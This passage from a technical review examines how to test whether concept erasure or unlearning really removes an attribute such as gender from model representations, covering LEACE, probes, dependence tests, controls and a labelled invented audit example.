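Even against linear classifiers, the guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. In the four-corner example, a classifier can draw a straight line between (1, 1) and the other corners, answer "woman" only on the (1, 1) side, and be right 75% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this line, because it minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when every review gets a probability of 0.5.

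He, Li and colleagues (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026) add that a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose the representation is a single number that is 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of men and 9 for the rest. Both averages are 0, but using the number itself as the score gives an AUC of 0.81. A fully trained logistic regression would give the number zero weight and get an AUC of 0.5.

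The guarantee also covers only the data on which the averages are equal. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested LEACE on the internal vectors of three language models that had been told to show or avoid traits such as sycophancy. They used 120 vectors to fit LEACE, 40 to train a new linear probe and 40 to test it. LEACE lowered the probe's average balanced accuracy from 89.3% to 66.3%, well above the 50% expected by chance. Averages estimated from only 120 vectors can be quite inaccurate, which probably explains much of the remaining accuracy above chance.

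Another test used a filter that shrinks some directions without deleting any. Balanced accuracy stayed at 89.3%, because a linear probe trained after filtering can give the shrunken directions larger weights. A probe trained before filtering, with its weights fixed, might have done worse and wrongly suggested that the filter had erased information.

Two linear probes can have very different accuracies on the same vectors. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (Sharma and Khattar, 2026) found that on image features erased with LEACE, a probe trained by gradient descent had an accuracy of about 0.51, while one calculated with a closed-form solver reached 0.83 to 0.96. Rounding in single-precision arithmetic caused the difference.

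### Predictions with more than two classes

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that even after a company erases gender from its vectors, a linear classifier trained on them can make predictions related to gender if it has more than two classes.

Their example uses the same four-corner pattern. Suppose the company sorts reviews into four product categories, and its classifier computes these scores from the two numbers r₁ and r₂:

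| Category | Score | Corner where it is highest | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | r₁ + r₂ | (1, 1) | Woman |
| Films | −r₁ + r₂ | (−1, 1) | Man |
| Music | −r₁ − r₂ | (−1, −1) | Woman |
| Games | r₁ − r₂ | (1, −1) | Man |

Each of the four category scores has the same average for women and men, as the linear guarantee requires. But choosing the category with the highest score is not a linear operation, and anyone who sees the predicted category can tell the writer's gender.

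Ravfogel and colleagues prove a more general version. If straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one gender, a multiclass linear classifier exists whose answers reveal almost the full bit of information about gender. Earlier work argued that a language model's last layer could not recover an erased concept because that layer is linear. This is true of the layer's scores, but the words selected from those scores can still reveal the concept. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and one trained to recognise products might not divide the space this way.

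Predictions with two classes, such as positive and negative sentiment, provably cannot reveal more about gender than the vectors do. The proof uses a family of linear classifiers that can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. With this family, vectors count as guarded only if no straight line separates the genders noticeably better than guessing.

Equal averages do not ensure this. In the four-corner example, a sentiment classifier that answers "positive" only at (1, 1) would give that answer only for women, so its answers would contain 0.31 bits of information about gender. Even a two-class prediction can therefore leak the attribute after LEACE.

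### Erasing nonlinear patterns

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly protect vectors against every nonlinear classifier while keeping their other content, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to remove something that no practical probe could find. They also note that erasers designed for one kernel (a function that measures the similarity of two vectors) have not worked well against other kernels.

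Some researchers avoid discriminators by building the removal of information into the model. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson (2022), in *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries*, did this for restricted Boltzmann machines, simple generative models with one layer of hidden units. They could also calculate how much the removal lowers the likelihood that the model assigns to the data.

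Simai and colleagues also train without a discriminator, but aim for complete independence. Their encoder turns a language model's vector into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the vector from the code and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code can omit it. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for dependence between the code and the attribute. The penalty is based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which, with suitable kernels and unlimited data, is zero only if the two are independent.

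Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code keeps as much information about the original vector as any independent code can. For an independent code Z, the mutual information is

I(R; Z) = H(R | A) − H(R | Z, A)

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, and the first term does not depend on the encoder. The theorem assumes that the rest of the vector's content is independent of the attribute. It also describes an ideal that training may not reach, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge, so they still need probes to find out how close training came.

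Their main probe was a neural network with five hidden layers, the strongest they found. They trained it three times on each set of codes and reported the highest accuracy. They then tried three other types of probe on codes for biographies and for two collections of tweets:

| Probe | Gender in biographies | Race in tweets (mention task) | Race in tweets (sentiment task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
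| Four-layer neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine with a kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

No type of probe was the strongest on all three. On the mention tweets, the neural network beat the baseline by 2.8 percentage points, but the nearest-neighbour probe, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, beat the baseline by 7.2. Testing with only the network would have missed more than half of the measurable leak.

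Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without a classifier. They calculated the HSIC on new data and compared it with the values from 500 random shufflings of the labels. They ran this test on 20 separate samples of each size at the 5% significance level, so about one sample in 20 should show dependence by chance even if there were none.

| Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
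|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both tasks | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Erased, mention task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Erased, sentiment task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

On the sentiment tweets, none of the three probes beat the baseline by more than one point, but ten of the 20 larger samples showed dependence. If the codes were independent of race, ten or more such results would occur about once in 100 million. The codes therefore still contain some information about race, though far less than the original vectors. The probes may have missed it partly because the classes were unbalanced, as in the earlier example of reviews written mostly by women.

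### Features that are only correlated with the attribute

Probes can also mislead in the other direction, by detecting an attribute that the model never represented separately. Suppose women wrote 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones, and the vector contains only the sentiment. A probe for gender will be right 80% of the time. This is a privacy leak, since the vector and gender are not independent, but the model has not learned to recognise gender.

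*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use correlated features even when it doesn't need them. The proof is for a linear probe that maximises its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution after very long training if the classes are separable.

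In the following example, the representation consists of two numbers, one for the writer's gender and one for sentiment. The first number alone is enough to determine every writer's gender, and the mix of sentiments is the same for both genders.

| Writer | Gender number | Sentiment number | Distance to boundary, gender only | Distance to boundary, both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
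| Woman | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Man | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Man | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only the gender number has a margin of 1. Giving both numbers equal weight increases the margin to 1.41, so the probe weights them equally. The margin increases because sentiment matches gender for the two writers closest to the gender-only boundary, even though it doesn't match overall.

Removal methods that rely on such a probe delete the wrong direction. If INLP deletes this probe's direction, the first and third vectors both become (0, 0) and lose their sentiment. The other two become (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which still reveal gender. A second round would delete the remaining direction and leave nothing. LEACE does better here because it doesn't train a probe. The women's average is (2, 0) and the men's is (−2, 0). These differ only in the gender number, so LEACE removes gender completely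 and keeps the sentiment.

Kumar and colleagues observed the same kind of damage in real data. In one experiment, the main task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". They began with a classifier trained not to rely on these words, so removing the concept should not have affected it. INLP still reduced it to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried between negation and contradiction, except zero.

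With adversarial training, a probe's accuracy on negation stopped falling at about the level achievable from the main-task label alone. The classifier still relied on negation words, even though the probe's accuracy was consistent with only the correlation between negation and the label remaining. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can be equally accurate on a representation that contains the concept and one that doesn't.

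They suggest several remedies:

- Train the clean probe on examples with the same main-task label, such as positive reviews only. Differences in the sentiment label then cannot help it predict gender.
- Apply the removal method to a classifier known not to use the concept, and reject the method if it makes the classifier start using it.
- Measure accuracy on the minority examples, where the usual correlation does not hold, and compare it with that of a clean classifier. If the two are 60% and 80% accurate, the *spuriousness score* is |1 − 60/80| = 0.25.
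- Create pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, and train the model to represent both texts in the same way. This works only as well as the pairs cover the concept.

He and colleagues develop the first idea into a way of separating two kinds of leak. The first is what the main-task label reveals by itself. If β is the difference between the share of women's reviews that are positive and the share of men's, the sentiment label alone gives an AUC for gender of

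½ + |β| / 2

With shares of 80% and 20%, sentiment alone gives an AUC of 0.8. A higher AUC would prove that the vector also reveals something about gender among reviews with the same sentiment, but a lower one would not rule this out.

This happened with chest X-rays. He and colleagues considered a hospital that shares vectors so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. Chest tubes are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a probe for chest tubes did worse than predicting them from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, a probe could still detect the tubes.

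LEACE cannot remove both kinds of leak without destroying the main task. Suppose women's and men's positive reviews have the same average vector, m₊, and their negative reviews have the same average, m₋. The difference between the averages of all women's and all men's reviews is then

β (m₊ − m₋)

This is zero only if sentiment is unrelated to gender or if positive and negative reviews have the same average. In the second case, no linear classifier can predict sentiment. If sentiment is related to gender, equalising the overall averages must therefore either remove the linear signal for sentiment or create a difference between women and men among positive reviews, negative reviews or both.

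Belrose and colleagues' results on biographies are consistent with this. They measured how much a profession classifier's accuracy differed between women and men in the same profession. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. Women's and men's vectors can have the same average over all biographies and still differ within a profession.

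He and colleagues therefore propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately for each main-task label. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost under ordinary LEACE, and the leak among patients with the same diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of the leak under ordinary LEACE. This version suits a hospital whose partners are allowed to know the diagnosis. It is not enough if the chest tube must stay secret from someone who has only the vectors, because the vectors still reveal the diagnosis, which in turn reveals the tube.

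In that case, making the code completely independent of the attribute also removes information about whatever the attribute depends on. Simai and colleagues measured this loss in a simulation. They generated data from three hidden quantities and made a four-class attribute depend more and more on one of them. A probe for the attribute stayed near the 25% chance level throughout. The code kept almost all the information about the other two quantities, but lost more information about the third as the attribute's dependence on it increased.

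## What should be tested and reported before claiming that an attribute has been removed?

Before claiming that an attribute has been removed, researchers should freeze the encoder, train several kinds of new probe on previously unused data, and show that every probe's accuracy falls within a preset margin of chance. They should also show that the same probes can detect the attribute when it is present. Even then, the claim applies only to the probes and the kind of data tested.

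### The procedure in order

1. State the claim before running any tests. It should name the attribute, the people or texts it covers, the classifiers the representation should withstand, and what an attacker will receive. Someone who gets only vectors can train a probe on them, but someone who gets the encoder's weights can also retrain the encoder. Researchers who write the claim afterwards can narrow it to whatever their probes failed to find.

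2. Fix the encoder. A probe measures one version of the vectors, and further training can change them. In *PROBE* (2026), a test for video generators that developers have edited to forget a concept, the model's parameters stay frozen for a further reason. Anything the test recovers must then come from the model and not from training during the test.

3. Divide the data into separate parts for fitting the eraser, training the probes, choosing between probes and final testing. If these parts overlap or depend on each other, scores can move above or below chance for reasons unrelated to the attribute. All reviews by one writer belong in the same part, because a probe might otherwise recognise the writer. The researchers should use the final part only once.

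4. Train fresh probes of several kinds, with several restarts each, until accuracy on validation data stops improving. Each kind can miss patterns that another finds, and a probe that stops early makes the encoder look better than it is. The default probe of Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, trains for at most 200 steps, whereas Pittaluga and colleagues needed millions for some of theirs. Their classifiers worked on image-like encodings, so 200 steps may be enough for ordinary vectors, but only a training curve can show that.

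5. Report the cross-entropy, the balanced accuracy and the confusion matrix for each probe. Any one of them can look like chance while another shows a leak. The confusion matrix also shows whether a probe scored at chance by giving the same answer every time.

6. Fit a decoder to the old discriminator's outputs, to check for reversal and other informative patterns of error. This takes little computing time and explains a low score that a fresh probe would only contradict.

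7. Compare the results with the right baselines, which are chance for attribute removal and a retrained model for unlearning. A random edit of the same size is also useful. Razdan and Balamurugan found that deleting 20 directions with INLP lowered a new probe's balanced accuracy from 89.3% to 66.9%, while deleting 20 random directions left it at 89.1%. The fall therefore came from the choice of directions and not from their number.

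8. Report what the encoder kept and how many encoders the researchers trained. An encoder that gives every input the same vector passes any test of removal. In one version of Pittaluga and colleagues' system, 75% of the encoder's outputs never varied. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration with five random seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off between task accuracy and leakage. A typical run would probably leak more, so anyone who selects an encoder this way should audit the selected one on new data.

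Researchers should pick the strongest probe on the validation data and then measure it on the final test data, because reporting the highest of several test scores raises the score that chance alone would produce. Rupa and Andy tried eight kinds of probe on one layer of a model they had trained to hide memorised texts. Logistic regression scored 54.8%, and the strongest nonlinear probe scored 78.9%. This gap is weak evidence of a nonlinear leak, because there were only seven pairs of texts and each figure is the higher of a and 1 − a, where a is the raw score. With shuffled labels, the best logistic regression score across five layers reached about 93% one time in 20.

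### Supporting a claim of absence

A score that does not differ significantly from chance is weak evidence of removal if the test is small. If a probe gets 56 of 100 balanced two-class items right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 66%, so its true accuracy could be at chance or almost two thirds. Razdan and Balamurugan apply the same reasoning to whether one part of an intervention changed a language model's behaviour. All 12 of their confidence intervals included zero, but they write that the estimates "do not establish equivalence", since some of the intervals also allowed sizeable effects.

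To support absence, researchers should choose the largest leak they would accept before they see any results, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. The interval extends a distance w on each side of the measured accuracy. To get a given w at 95% confidence, the number of independent test items must be about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

where p is the chance level. For two balanced classes, a half-width of two percentage points takes about 2,400 items, one point takes 9,600 and half a point takes 38,400.

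The margin has to be wider than the half-width of the confidence interval. With 2,400 items and a margin of two points, an encoder would pass only if the probe scored almost exactly 50%. With a margin of four points, it would pass if the probe scored between 48% and 52%, as a probe guessing at random does about 95% of the time. The margin should extend below chance as well as above it, because a classifier that reliably scores below chance will score above it when its answers are reversed. If the encoder has to pass with every probe, testing several probes does not make a false claim of absence more likely.

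Avitan and colleagues used a much finer threshold. They tried to erase three concepts, including gender, from the vectors of 13 language models, and counted an erasure as "at chance" if a new probe's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the majority baseline. Each test set had 2,400 items. On balanced classes, a probe that guessed independently on each item would score that close to the baseline only about 39% of the time. Yet their best method met this threshold in 35 of 39 cases when they allowed it to reduce accuracy on other tasks by up to ten points.

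Two features of the study may explain this. The method edits the vectors in rounds, and the researchers reported the round whose test accuracy was closest to the baseline. Also, a probe that always gives the most common answer matches the baseline exactly, with no sampling error. The method may still work well, and on average it did far better than linear erasure. But the number of cases at chance does not show that the attribute is absent, and Avitan and colleagues describe their figures as measurements under a fixed probe protocol rather than guarantees.

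A margin on average accuracy can also hide severe leaks that affect few people. Suppose the vectors completely reveal the gender of 8% of writers and nothing about the rest. The best probe would be right 54% of the time, four points above chance. Researchers should also report accuracy on the items where the probe is most confident. If the data include several reviews by each writer, they should calculate confidence intervals by resampling writers rather than reviews.

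### Accuracy is a weak test for small leaks

Rosenblatt and colleagues compared two tests of whether two groups differ. One trains a classifier and checks whether its accuracy is above chance. The other checks whether the groups have different averages, using Hotelling's T² statistic, which measures the distance between the averages while accounting for the variance and correlation of each vector's entries. Using earlier mathematical results for large samples, they calculated that a linear classifier tested on a held-out half of the data needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as the T² test to detect a difference equally reliably.

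The gap was also large in real data. In brain scans of people listening to sounds, the researchers looked for regions whose activity distinguished voices from other sounds. A test of averages found 1,232 regions and an accuracy test found 441, with 399 regions found by both.

Accuracy loses power partly because it reduces each prediction to right or wrong, and partly because the held-out items are not used to train the classifier. With 40 items, accuracy can take only 41 values, so it often stays the same when the data change slightly. The comparison also favours tests of averages, because the simulated groups mostly differed in their averages.

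Linear erasure makes the class averages equal, so a test that compares averages would find little even if nonlinear information about the attribute remained. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that researchers can also compare averages after a nonlinear transformation of the data. The HSIC test that Simai and colleagues used works in a similar way, and on the sentiment tweets it detected information about the attribute that their probes had largely missed.

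Such tests cannot prove independence either. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that a test based on HSIC has to assume that any dependence is smooth. Without that restriction, a complicated enough function could fit a pattern in a finite sample even if the two variables were independent. An attribute stored in encrypted form would violate the assumption.

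An audit should include both a dependence test, which is better at detecting a small leak, and an accuracy test, which shows how much an attacker could gain from the leak. Rosenblatt and colleagues accept accuracy tests for questions about what a particular classifier can extract. For small data sets, they recommend training classifiers on many samples drawn with replacement and testing each one on the items its sample missed. Averaging the results gives each item a fractional score instead of marking it right or wrong.

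### Models in which the answer is known

A probe's failure to find an attribute is weak evidence of removal unless the same probe would have succeeded with the attribute present. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a case where they know the attribute is present. A negative control, where they know it is absent, shows how high the probe scores without it. Rupa and Andy's negative control was a language model with random weights. Their measure of memorisation averaged 18.8 percentage points on that model and 32.3 on the trained one, so more than half of the trained model's average score did not depend on it having memorised anything.

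In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built controls for the tests researchers use to judge unlearning. Kaleem taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of 108 invented people, using 12 possible cities. The models then had to forget 48 of these people and remember the other 60. Another 48 people, whom neither model had learned about, served as a check for general damage.

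For each language model, Kaleem made three kinds of control:

- In the present control, the model learned all the facts and forgot none.
- In the absent control, Kaleem trained the original model again without the 48 people.
- In the suppressed controls, the model learned all the facts and then went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen. The vectors in those layers stayed identical to those of the present control, so the facts were still there.

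Kaleem compared these with models produced by real unlearning methods. NPO trains a model to avoid the forgotten answers, and RMU pushes the internal vectors for forgotten facts in a random direction. To qualify for the comparison, a model had to answer at most 15% of the forgotten questions correctly, keep at least 80% of its accuracy on the other facts, and stay close to its original performance on ordinary text. A third method, gradient difference, never met these conditions. NPO qualified on Qwen3 only after Kaleem relaxed the condition on ordinary text, and RMU never qualified on GPT-2.

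Each test gave every forgotten person a score, and Kaleem used the AUC to compare a model's scores with those of the absent control. An AUC of 0.5 means the test cannot distinguish the model from one that never learned the facts. The suppressed controls had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.55 when scored on their answers, so a test of answers alone would have missed facts that were certainly present. The table shows three tests that examine the model's internals or retrain it. The logit lens applies the model's last step to vectors from earlier layers, to see which answer those vectors make most likely. The relearning test trains the model on half of the forgotten people and measures how much it improves on the other half.

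| Test on Qwen3 | Suppressed controls | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens on the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

All three tests distinguished the controls with suppressed facts from the control without them, but they gave conflicting results for RMU. The probe found no more information about the facts in the RMU model than in a model that had never learned them, yet the RMU model relearned them faster than the control that still had them. Kaleem concludes that probe accuracy at chance is not enough to show removal.

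The evidence that probes and relearning also disagree about NPO is weaker. On Qwen3, NPO's AUCs for the last-layer probe and for relearning are almost the same, and with 48 people an AUC can easily be off by 0.1. The difference appears mainly when Kaleem rescales the results so that the absent control is 0 and the present control is 1. NPO then scores 0.01 to 0.11 with probes and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning, but Kaleem warns that the relearning scale is unstable where the two controls barely differ. On GPT-2, the two NPO models had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.61 with probes, and 0.69 and 0.61 with relearning.

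Linear probes and relearning tests can give different results without either being wrong. A linear probe measures what a linear classifier can read from one layer's vectors. Relearning also depends on the model's weights, which may still be close to values that produced the facts, and the vectors may contain nonlinear traces that the probe missed. Probes matter more when an attacker receives only the vectors, because that attacker cannot retrain the model. If a developer releases the weights, the audit should include relearning.

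Every model that had gone through unlearning could be flagged by the probability it gave the correct city, which was much lower than in the absent control (AUCs of 0.10 to 0.17). A model that never learned about a person should not systematically give the right answer a low probability, so an unusually low one is a trace of the fact, much as with a reversed discriminator. Part of the drop came from general damage, since NPO also lowered the correct answer's probability for people no model had learned about. To find out whether the remaining trace identifies the city, an auditor could check how often the true city is the least probable of the 12.

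Controls need checking too. Kaleem used LEACE as a case of known removal and reports that probe accuracy afterwards was 0% at every layer. Chance was 8.3%, and random guesses for 48 people would all be wrong only 1.5% of the time. Kaleem had fitted LEACE to the same people whose cities the probes then predicted, so the score is probably an artefact of LEACE making the averages for each city equal. Testing the probes on people who weren't used to fit LEACE would have been a better control.

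### An invented audit

This example, including its data and results, is invented. A company wants to share review vectors with a partner but hide the writer's age group, which has four equally common classes. The partner can run its own reviews through the encoder but cannot see or change the encoder's weights. The claim covers four kinds of classifier, and the company decides in advance that every accuracy must be between 22% and 28%, within three points of the 25% chance level.

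The company fixes the encoder and collects 20,000 reviews by different writers, none of which it used in training. It uses 12,000 to train the probes and the decoder, 4,000 for validation and 4,000 for the final test. For an accuracy near 25%, the confidence interval is plus or minus 1.3 points.

The first encoder fails, so the company trains a second one with a uniform target and several discriminators. Because the first results influenced the new design, the company collects another 4,000 reviews for its final test.

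| Accuracy on the final test | First encoder | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Old discriminator, argmax reading | 3% | 24.6% |
| Old discriminator, argmin reading | 88% | 25.3% |
| Decoder fitted to the old discriminator's output | 89% | 25.2% |
| Fresh logistic regression | 90% | 25.2% |
| Fresh neural network | 91% | 26.1% |
| Fresh nearest-neighbour probe | 87% | 24.7% |
| Fresh decision trees | 88% | 25.5% |
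| Sentiment prediction | 92% | 90% |

The first encoder's discriminator classifies 120 of 4,000 reviews correctly, while guessing would get about 1,000 right. By Fano's inequality, its answers hold at least 0.27 of the 2 bits needed to identify the age group. The argmin reading, which the company chose on the validation data, raises this lower bound to 1.28 bits, and the fresh neural network raises it to 1.42 bits. As a positive control, the company trains the same kind of network on an encoder without any removal, where the network scores 93%. Adversarial training therefore made the discriminator wrong but removed very little information about the age group.

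For the second encoder, the neural network has the highest accuracy, with a confidence interval from 24.7% to 27.5%. All the probes' intervals lie inside the margin. No fresh probe has a cross-entropy below 2 bits, the value that equal probabilities would give. The confusion matrices show that the probes use all four answers and make no consistent mistakes. If the neural network had scored 26.5%, its interval would have run from 25.1% to 27.9%. The encoder would still have passed, but the company would have had to report a small leak.

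An average accuracy of 28% could still be consistent with a complete leak for 4% of writers, so the company checks the 200 reviews where the network is most confident. The network is right on 54 of them, or 27%. If it had found such a leak and made confident predictions for those writers, it would have been right on at least 160.

The company also plants a leak to check that the probes can find one. It marks 8% of the vectors with a pattern that reveals the age group, so a perfect classifier would score 31%. A newly trained network scores 30.4%, with an interval from 29.0% to 31.8%, so the encoder fails the test, as it should. A natural leak might be harder to find than the planted one, so this check shows only that the test can detect a leak of about this size and kind.

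The results support these statements:

| Result | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| First encoder, discriminator at 3% | "The discriminator is wrong far more often than chance, so the vectors contain information about age group." | "The vectors hide age group almost perfectly." |
| First encoder, argmin reading at 88% | "The discriminator's least probable class identifies the age group of 88% of new writers." | "The discriminator can no longer detect age group." |
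| First encoder, fresh probe at 91% | "A newly trained classifier identifies age group 91% of the time, so the encoder has not removed it." | "Adversarial training made age group difficult to recover." |
| Second encoder, all tests passed | "On new reviews from the same site, four kinds of newly trained classifier scored within three points of chance." | "The vectors contain no information about age group." |

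The last statement is limited because failure to recover a concept "does not prove complete removal", as *PROBE* says of its own test. The company would need another audit before sharing vectors from a different site, where age might show in other ways, or before giving the partner the encoder's weights.
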